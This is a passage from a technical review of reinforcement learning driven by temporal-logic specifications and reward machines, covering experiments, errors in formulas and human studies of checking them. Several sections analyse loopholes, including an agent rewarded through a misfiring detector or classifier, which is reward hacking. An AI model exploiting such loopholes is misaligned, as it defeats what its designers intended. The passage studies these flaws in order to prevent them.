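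Jothimurugan and colleagues ran the TLTL reward as a baseline on a simulated robot that moves in a plane for 40 steps. The robot started at (5, 0), and every task required it to stay out of a square obstacle between there and (5, 10). They measured the probability that the robot satisfied the specification. SPECTRL came close to 100 percent in all five runs on the first four tasks below, and in four of five runs on the last two.

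| Points to visit | Policy trained with the TLTL reward |
|---|---|
| (5, 10) | similar in some runs, but slower |
| (5, 10), (5, 0) | similar in some runs |
| (5, 10) or (10, 0), then (10, 10) | similar in some runs, but slower |
| (5, 10), (5, 0), (10, 0) | poor |
| (5, 10), (5, 0), (10, 0), (10, 10) | poor |
| (5, 10), (5, 0), (10, 0), (10, 10), (0, 0) | poor |

A seventh task added a fuel limit to the first. The TLTL policy also learned to move a cart right and back while balancing a pole, again more slowly than SPECTRL. The round trip in the second row doesn't need memory, because the robot can pass the obstacle on one side going up and on the other coming down, and the task is over when it returns. In the fourth row, the robot has to leave (5, 0) twice in different directions, and the baseline fails.

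Unlike the 2017 system, this baseline trained a single network by random search over the weights, without separate parameters for each time step. SPECTRL had both memory and a separate network for each stage. Memory alone was also not enough. When Jothimurugan and colleagues removed the partial credit for unfinished runs, the search could learn only if it happened to find a policy that completed the whole task.

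Belta's own group had turned to automata in 2018, and its experiment comes closer to isolating memory. *Automata Guided Reinforcement Learning With Demonstrations* (Li, Ma and Belta, 2018) dropped the "always" operator from TLTL so that a program could translate any formula into a finite-state automaton. The policy takes the automaton's current state as an input. The reward no longer has to be held until the end of the run, because at every step it equals the robustness of the condition for leaving that state. If the robot must next reach the green disk, for example, its reward rises as it gets closer to the disk.

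A simulated Baxter arm learned to visit a red, a green and a blue disk in that order using a reward based on an automaton, and the policy then worked on the real robot without further training. A second policy was trained on a hand-written reward with almost the same values, based on the distance to the next disk. That reward used a record of the disks already visited, but the policy did not receive the record as an input. In ten trials with a limit of 100 steps, the automaton policy took 36 steps on average, with or without human demonstrations in training, and the second policy took about 100. Since the two rewards were so similar, most of that gap must come from differences in the policies' inputs and training. Training runs for the automaton policy could also start at a late stage of the task, which made the later stages easier to learn.

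Most of these methods failed on longer tasks. In *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications*, Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2021) tested them on five tasks of increasing length in a simulated building with 16 rooms. Policies trained with the TLTL reward did poorly, again because they lacked memory. SPECTRL and two methods based on reward machines have memory, but they also failed from the third task on. The method that succeeded, DIRL, trains a separate policy for each leg of the journey, estimates how often each policy succeeds and uses a shortest-path algorithm to choose the most reliable route.

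### Reward machines

Most of the methods so far start from a specification and generate a reward. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) cite the 2017 TLTL paper as earlier work of this kind but take a different approach. They argue that designers have to program the reward function anyway, so the learning algorithm might as well have access to the code. They introduced reward machines in 2018 as a format for such code, and the 2020 paper adds a cleaner definition and new learning methods.

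A reward machine has a finite set $U$ of states, an initial state $u_0$, a set $F$ of terminal states and two functions:

$$\delta_u : U \times 2^{\mathcal P} \to U \cup F, \qquad \delta_r : U \to [S \times A \times S \to \mathbb{R}].$$

$\mathcal P$ is a set of events, such as "the agent is at the office", and a *labelling function* reports which of them are true after each step. From the current machine state and the true events, $\delta_u$ gives the next machine state. $\delta_r$ gives the reward function that applies in the current one. A simple reward machine just attaches a number to each transition. Their running example is an agent on a grid that must bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations:

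| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee | gets coffee | Has coffee | 0 |
| No coffee | breaks a decoration | End | 0 |
| Has coffee | reaches the office | End | 1 |
| Has coffee | breaks a decoration | End | 0 |

Reaching the office earns a reward of 1 or 0 depending on what happened before, so the reward is non-Markovian in the grid position $s$. Pairing $s$ with the machine state $u$, as Sadigh and colleagues had done with their automaton, makes the reward Markovian, and any standard algorithm can then learn a policy. A finite machine can express sequences, alternatives and loops, but it cannot count without limit.

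With access to the machine, the algorithm can also ask what a step would have been worth at another stage of the task. Suppose the agent wanders into the office without coffee. Ordinary Q-learning records that this earned nothing. Toro Icarte and colleagues take the same movement from $s$ to $s'$ under action $a$ and generate one experience for every machine state $\bar u$:

$$(s, \bar u) \;\xrightarrow{\;a\;}\; (s', \bar u') \quad \text{with reward} \quad \delta_r(\bar u)(s,a,s').$$

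$\bar u'$ is the state the machine would have moved to from $\bar u$. One of these experiences shows that the same step would have earned 1 if the agent had been carrying coffee, so the agent learns the way to the office before it has ever found the coffee. The invented experiences are accurate because the machine state doesn't affect how the world moves. With tabular Q-learning, the method still converges to an optimal policy. Nothing similar is possible with a TLTL score, because it is computed from the run as a whole.

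A second, hierarchical method trains a small policy for each transition of the machine and a higher-level policy to choose among them. It often learns faster at first but can settle on a worse policy, because each small policy finishes its own stage as quickly as possible. In the coffee task, the agent goes to the nearest coffee station even if another would make the whole trip shorter.

The hardest tests used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with six joints and continuous actions. In one task it had to run back and forth between two points as often as possible in 1,000 steps, earning a reward of 1,000 per lap minus a small penalty for effort. Over 20 training runs, agents with counterfactual experiences averaged about 9 laps by the end, and agents with the hierarchical method about 6. The hierarchical agents reached each point at full speed and overshot, while the counterfactual agents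 learned to brake first. The underlying algorithm alone, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), did no better than random after 30 million steps. It hardly ever completed a lap, so it had almost no rewards to learn from. Lack of memory doesn't explain this failure, because DDPG also received the machine state as input.

Counterfactual experiences help only if the agent sometimes does by accident what another stage requires. In a second task, the agent had to run through a chain of points and was rewarded only at the last one. Counterfactual experiences added little there and gave unreliable results, while the hierarchical method reached the end in under 90 steps.

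### Margins and stages

TLTL and reward machines preserve different information. A TLTL score includes the margin, so passing a vase at 1 meter can score higher than passing it at 1 centimeter. In the coffee machine, neither pass triggers an event. The machine does record the stage of the task, which a policy trained on a TLTL score has no access to. A designer can add distances to the full version of a reward machine through each state's reward function, but must write those functions by hand.

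Toro Icarte and others showed in 2019 how to translate several formal languages into reward machines. This addressed Li, Ma and Belta's objection in 2018 that users must design the machines manually. Detecting events is harder to automate. Toro Icarte and colleagues assume that the detectors behind the labelling function never make mistakes, which they call unrealistic for many real problems.

Two papers from 2026 combine reward machines with STL, the time-bounded logic from which TLTL descends. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) uses STL formulas to define the machine's events. A formula such as "too close to the car ahead for ten steps" describes a stretch of time, so its robustness may not yet be known when the machine has to update. A monitoring program therefore computes the lowest and highest values the robustness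 could still take. The machine changes state once the lowest value rises above a threshold or the highest value falls below a threshold.

In the first test, an agent had to pick up a key and open a door, with five training runs per method and grid size. On a 12 × 12 grid, the agent with the machine finished in 27 steps on average, while a standard agent took 926 and usually failed. On a 7 × 7 grid, the two did equally well. The test provides little evidence about STL, because "has the key" is an event that an ordinary reward machine could handle.

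The cart-pole test makes better use of the logic. The cart had to visit region A on the left and then stay in region B on the right while balancing its pole. It earned 1 per step at first, 2 after reaching A and 10 in B. Staying in B earns the most, but some agents never left A and ended with a total of about 800. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues wrote an STL formula for staying in A, "at some point between steps 100 and 200, the cart begins 300 steps on the left side", and added a second machine that ends the episode when the formula holds. All ten training runs then reached about 3,000. A designer still chose the rewards of 1, 2 and 10 by hand, and when several machines run in parallel, the total reward is a weighted sum.

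Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, generate the whole machine from an STL formula. They also object to maximizing expected robustness, the objective of the 2017 paper, because a policy can achieve a high average by scoring very high in a few runs and violating the formula in the rest. For example, a policy that scores +10 in a fifth of its runs and −1 in the others averages 1.2, which is higher than a policy that always scores +0.5, even though the first violates the formula in four runs out of five. Aksaray and colleagues had found that training for robustness raised the satisfaction rate on a small grid, but this is not guaranteed in general.

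Time bounds make the memory more complicated. For example, a robot may be required to eventually reach the region between positions 3 and 5 and, whenever it leaves after that, to return within one time unit. Each departure starts a new deadline, so the machine keeps a list of entries with one clock each. When the robot leaves, part of the machine's weight moves to a new entry whose clock starts at zero, and the rest still tracks further departures. The reward at each step is proportional to the weight in accepting states, where the formula is on course to hold.

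Bozkurt and colleagues convert margins into probabilities by treating each measurement as if it contained random noise. In their example, a robot exactly on the edge of the region counts as inside with probability 0.5, a robot at position 3.1 with probability 0.6, and one at least half a unit inside with probability 1. At 3.1, the remaining 0.4 counts as a departure. Half of that goes to a new clock and half returns to watching, so the step earns 0.8 of the full reward. The robot therefore has a reason to stay clear of the edge but gains nothing more beyond half a unit, so a large margin at one moment cannot make up for a violation at another.

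They prove that a policy with the maximum return of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. Lower returns are harder to interpret. When a formula joins two requirements with "and", the machine splits its weight between them, so a run that meets only one can still collect that requirement's share of the reward. The list of clocks also has a fixed capacity, and any weight that doesn't fit counts as failed.

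The experiments required a signal to rise above 3 and later fall below −3 without leaving the range from −6 to 6. A harder version also required the signal to return to the center within 30 steps after each visit. In several simulated environments, with five seeds each, the STL machines learned faster than methods that use robustness as the reward and give the policy a record of past states. Policies trained with the STL machines satisfied the formulas more often and also scored higher on robustness, which the other methods were trained to maximize.

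## Whether a formal specification prevents a misspecified reward

Li and colleagues claim that TLTL not only speeds up learning but also guarantees that any run scoring above zero satisfies the formula. Success on one requirement therefore cannot make up for violating another, as it can in a weighted sum.

However, the guarantee applies only to runs that score above zero. Suppose a task has two requirements and the reward is the lower of their two scores. A run that scores −0.4 and −0.3 violates both requirements, yet it earns more than a run that scores −0.5 and 0.3, which violates only one. The guarantee also covers only the formula, so the designer still has to write one that describes the intended task.

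### The 2017 formulas, read literally

Li and colleagues do not discuss the consequences described here, but each follows from their formulas and scoring rules.

In the first simulated task, the gripper must "eventually always" be within 0.2 of the goal, which Li, Vasile and Belta paraphrase as staying there. To score this requirement, one finds the lowest margin in each stretch that runs to the end of the trajectory, then takes the highest of these. The result always equals the margin at the last step, because every stretch includes that step and one stretch contains nothing else. A gripper that reaches a point at step 20 and holds still therefore scores no better on this requirement than one that wanders for 199 steps and passes through the same point at full speed on the last. Similarly, under "eventually always, the floor is clear", the cleaning robot can spill trash throughout the run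 without lowering its score, provided the floor is clear at the final step.

Greenman, Prasad and colleagues read the operators the same way in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, where they accept "eventually always green" as a correct finite-run formula for "green is on in the final state". A designer who wants the gripper to stay for the last 50 steps must specify this with a time bound, which is optional in TLTL.

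The second task includes a ban on returning to a goal: if the gripper is at a goal, then from the next step on it is never there again. As noted earlier, this allows only one time step in each goal region. It also limits the score. Suppose a run scores $\rho > 0$ and the gripper enters a goal region at step $u$. The visit must have a margin of at least $\rho$, so $d_u \le 0.2 - \rho$. The ban must also score at least $\rho$ at the step before, which requires $d_{u-1} \ge 0.2 + \rho$. The gripper therefore covers at least $2\rho$ in a single step, and

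$$\rho \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{distance covered in that step}).$$

If the gripper moves 0.02 per step, no run can score above 0.01, and the best runs touch only the edge of each region and leave immediately. A pass through the center at that speed takes about 20 steps and violates the formula. The reward favors speed at the goals, although nobody asked for it. A better ban would be "if the gripper is at the goal now and away from it at the next step, it never returns".

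The toast formula has a different gap, because none of its predicates refers to the toast. They describe the gripper's position, orientation and opening, and according to the preprint, the system does not track the object. If the bread slipped out on the way, the run would earn the same reward. The guarantee covers only the gripper, though that was good enough in the experiment, where the bread went into the toaster every time.

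The preprint also gives the toast reward in full, but with an error. For "never in the table region or the toaster region", the rules take the smaller of the two clearances at each step, but the printed equation takes the larger, so avoiding just one of the regions would be enough. If the two regions don't overlap, no collision could make that term negative. The published version omits the equation, and there is no evidence that Li and colleagues trained the robot on it. A program that builds the score from the formula would not make this mistake, which is a reason to generate rewards automatically rather than write them by hand.

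A few lines of algebra were enough to find these problems, without running a robot. Defenders of formal specification can fairly reply that this is an advantage of their approach, because a designer can inspect a formula, test it on invented runs and correct it before training starts. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes a tool for this purpose, STL Debugger. The user writes a formula, uses generated examples to check what it means, often finds that it differs from what they intended, and revises it. The researchers used the tool on their own formulas for dangerous driving situations and found it useful even for people trained in logic.

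A designer can also test a weighted sum on invented runs, as the example of the robot in the far corner showed. But a weighted sum only ranks runs, and each change of weights may reorder them all. With a formula, each run either satisfies it or violates it, and the designer can compare that result directly with their own judgment of the run.

### Whether people can check a formula

That reply depends on people noticing when a formula is wrong. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, who wrote *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), began to doubt that people do at a research talk. A roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL, and neither the roboticist nor the audience, who knew some LTL, noticed. Greenman and colleagues then asked students and researchers to translate short statements about colored lights or a locomotive into LTL and back. The later study by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues included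 formulas on finite runs, the kind TLTL uses.

| Group | Errors writing formulas | Errors reading formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 57 logic students | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers who had used or studied LTL | 28% | 15% |
| 11 logic students, thinking aloud | 47% | 24% |
| 22 students, finite runs | 21% | 16% |
| 18 students, finite runs | 25% | 16% |
| 24 people from a symposium on finite-run logics | 34% | 20% |

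The two studies used different questions, and the symposium group worked under time pressure, so the rows can't be used to rank the groups. But every group made more mistakes writing formulas than reading them, and a reward designer has to write formulas.

The most common mistake in the 2022 study's writing task was to leave out an "always". Many people also believed that "A until B" holds even if B never happens. Greenman and colleagues point out that someone with this belief can still write a correct formula. In "A until B, and eventually B", the second clause is redundant, but the writer may have added it because they think "until" does not require B. The toast formula has the same redundancy, since it requires the gripper to stay closed until it reaches the slot and also to reach the slot eventually. The extra clause does not change the score, because "eventually B" never scores lower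 than "A until B", and Li and colleagues may have included it for clarity.

In another question in the finite-run study, participants had to write a formula for "red is on exactly once". Fourteen people, including some from the symposium, wrote one that means "at some point red is on, and after that never again". This formula allows red to come on any number of times before that point. Here "exactly once" means at exactly one time step, so the correct answer adds a clause of the same form as the 2017 paper's ban on returning to a goal.

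A reward designer has to judge whether *every* run that satisfies the formula would be acceptable, which is harder than translation. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people a similar question, 13 of them familiar with formal methods. Each participant saw 30 positions from a game of capture the flag on a grid, each with an STL specification for the blue team's plans. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, whether some could lose, or whether no plan could meet it.

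Average accuracy was 45 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50 percent. Participants tended to answer "valid", so they usually recognized valid specifications and usually missed ones that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest they may have stopped looking once they had found a winning plan. Replacing the symbols with English text or a decision tree made no significant difference. People familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but they were just as confident when they were wrong.

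This bias matters for rewards because a loophole is a run that satisfies the formula but defeats its purpose, and people overlooked such runs. Training did not clearly correct the bias. In *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) had people learn by active practice, with or without feedback. Overall accuracy was 65 percent, and neither kind of practice led to significantly different accuracy from no practice.

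Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that claimed formal specifications were interpretable to humans. None reported testing the claim on anyone but the paper's own authors. Siu and colleagues' own experiment is limited because the participants were new to the game and had no software to help them. It also did not include hand-written rewards, so it does not show whether a table of weights would be easier to check.

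Better notation may help. *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024) reports a survey of 25 people with science or engineering backgrounds, who understood a robot's sorting task faster and more accurately when the specification was split into levels. But the survey excluded low-accuracy responses, so it left out people who may have needed the help most. Siu and colleagues recommend showing example runs beside a formula. Given the bias they found, the most useful examples would be bad runs that the formula allows.

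### High averages and frequent failures

Even a correct formula has to become a training objective, and Li and colleagues chose expected robustness. Bozkurt and colleagues' objection that a high average can hide frequent failures therefore applies. A policy that scores 1 on 60 percent of its runs and fails the rest with −0.5 averages 0.4, which beats a policy that satisfies the formula on every run with a score of 0.1.

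The learning algorithm, REPS, can strengthen this preference because it weights a run with score $\rho$ by $\exp(\rho/\eta)$. With $\eta$ at 0.2, a run that scores 1 gets 90 times the weight of a run that scores 0.1, and the failures at −0.5 get almost no weight. If luck decides which runs succeed, the new policy repeats the risky behavior, since the failures have little effect on the update.

Aksaray and colleagues had already treated the probability of success and expected robustness as separate aims. Early experiments suggest that the two often favor the same behavior. In two simulations of robot navigation, *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning* found that training for robustness did better on both measures than training for probability of success. This makes sense when one behavior serves both aims. For example, a robot that keeps well away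 from walls also hits fewer of them. The aims conflict when a riskier route leads to a much larger margin.

A designer can instead set a minimum margin $\delta$ and maximize the probability of reaching it. *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) does this for time robustness, which measures how far events can shift in time. In the example above, with $\delta = 0.05$, the objective gives the steady policy 1 and the gambler 0.6. But each run now counts as either 1 or 0, which removes the partial credit that made robustness attractive. A designer who keeps expected robustness for training can at least measure the share of runs that satisfy the specification before using the policy.

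### When the predicates are wrong

A formula describes the world through predicates, which a program evaluates from sensor data. TLTL's margin is an advantage here because errors smaller than the margin cannot change the verdict. If every predicate compares a distance in meters with a threshold, a run that scores 0.08 satisfies the formula in reality as long as the position error stays below 8 centimeters throughout. The margin does not protect against a larger error, such as marking the toaster slot 10 centimeters from its true position.

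Reward machines and LTL-based methods usually rely on a labelling function, separate code that reports events such as "has coffee". Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026), in *Do It for HER*, criticize the common practice of treating this code as a black box, because it is prone to errors and makes the formulas harder to interpret. A reader who sees "has coffee" in a formula cannot tell what the code checks. The paper names the 2017 logic as a notable exception, since a condition such as "distance below 0.2" appears in the formula itself. Its own language also allows conditions that mix data types, for instance that a warehouse robot is within a certain radius of a position and carries an item with a certain ID that weighs less than 10. A general-purpose solver evaluates these conditions, so the designer doesn't have to write code to detect each one, but the position, ID and weight still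 have to be correct.

A false label can do lasting damage in a reward machine because the machine remembers it. Suppose a detector wrongly reports "has coffee" at 1 percent of time steps, independently each time. Over 200 steps, the chance of at least one false report is

$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87.$$

One such report moves the machine to "has coffee", and the agent then earns its reward by walking into the office without coffee. The machine state is also no longer a reliable record of what has happened.

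Several groups have studied reward machines with noisy or uncertain labels. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) learns the labelling function by training a classifier on a fixed set of recorded runs in which every state is correctly labelled. The agent then practices any task written as a reward machine over those labels, computing its own rewards from the classifier's output. In an image-based grid world and a simulated robotics domain, agents trained this way performed better, as judged by the true labels, than agents whose models learned whole tasks without breaking them into labels.

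Evaluation should use the true labels because the agent doesn't receive them in training. It is rewarded whenever the classifier outputs success, so training can lead it to states that the classifier wrongly labels as successful. A correct reward machine cannot prevent this form of reward hacking.

### Specifications from language models and from data

If people write formulas badly, software could write them instead. Li, Klassen and colleagues note that software can often translate natural-language commands into formal languages. People would then read formulas more often than write them, and participants in Greenman's surveys made fewer errors reading formulas than writing them. But users would still have to judge whether a formula allows anything bad, and most of Siu's participants did this poorly. In the peg task described earlier, the generated formula and the benchmark's own test differed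 on whether the robot had to let go, and someone has to decide which one expresses the task.

Other researchers learn the specification from data. In *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, Dewidar and Umili (2025) train a neural network to learn both the labels and the reward machine by predicting the rewards in past episodes from the states. The agent then uses the machine's state as memory. On tasks such as visiting items in order while avoiding others, it generally learned better than agents with recurrent neural networks, the usual form of learned memory. Dewidar and Umili gave the network the correct number of symbols, which they call unrealistic for many real problems.

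Their method addresses memory and doesn't correct a misspecified reward. The environment supplies the reward, so if that reward is wrong, a machine that fits it perfectly reproduces the mistake. A compact machine might make the mistake easier to see, but nothing in the training ensures that the learned symbols match concepts a person would recognize.

Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, instead infer the reward machine from behavior. They argue that specifying one by hand is laborious and prone to errors that can lead to unintended behavior. They observe an agent that already performs the task well, without seeing its rewards, labels or machine states. If the agent acts differently in the same place after two different histories, those histories must have led to different machine states. A solver then searches for a machine and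 a set of labels that satisfy all these constraints.

They prove that histories need be no longer than the number of environment states times the square of the largest number of machine states allowed. For a grid of 25 cells and at most three machine states, that is 225 steps. A solution that satisfies the constraints from histories of this length also satisfies those from longer ones. A second version of the method chooses which histories to extend so that it needs less data.

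Several reward machines can explain the same behavior, and the method recovers one that is equivalent to the original only in the environment where the agent acted. If a corridor closes or a new obstacle appears, two machines that both explain the observed actions may lead to different actions. The person who wants the task done would still have to choose between them.
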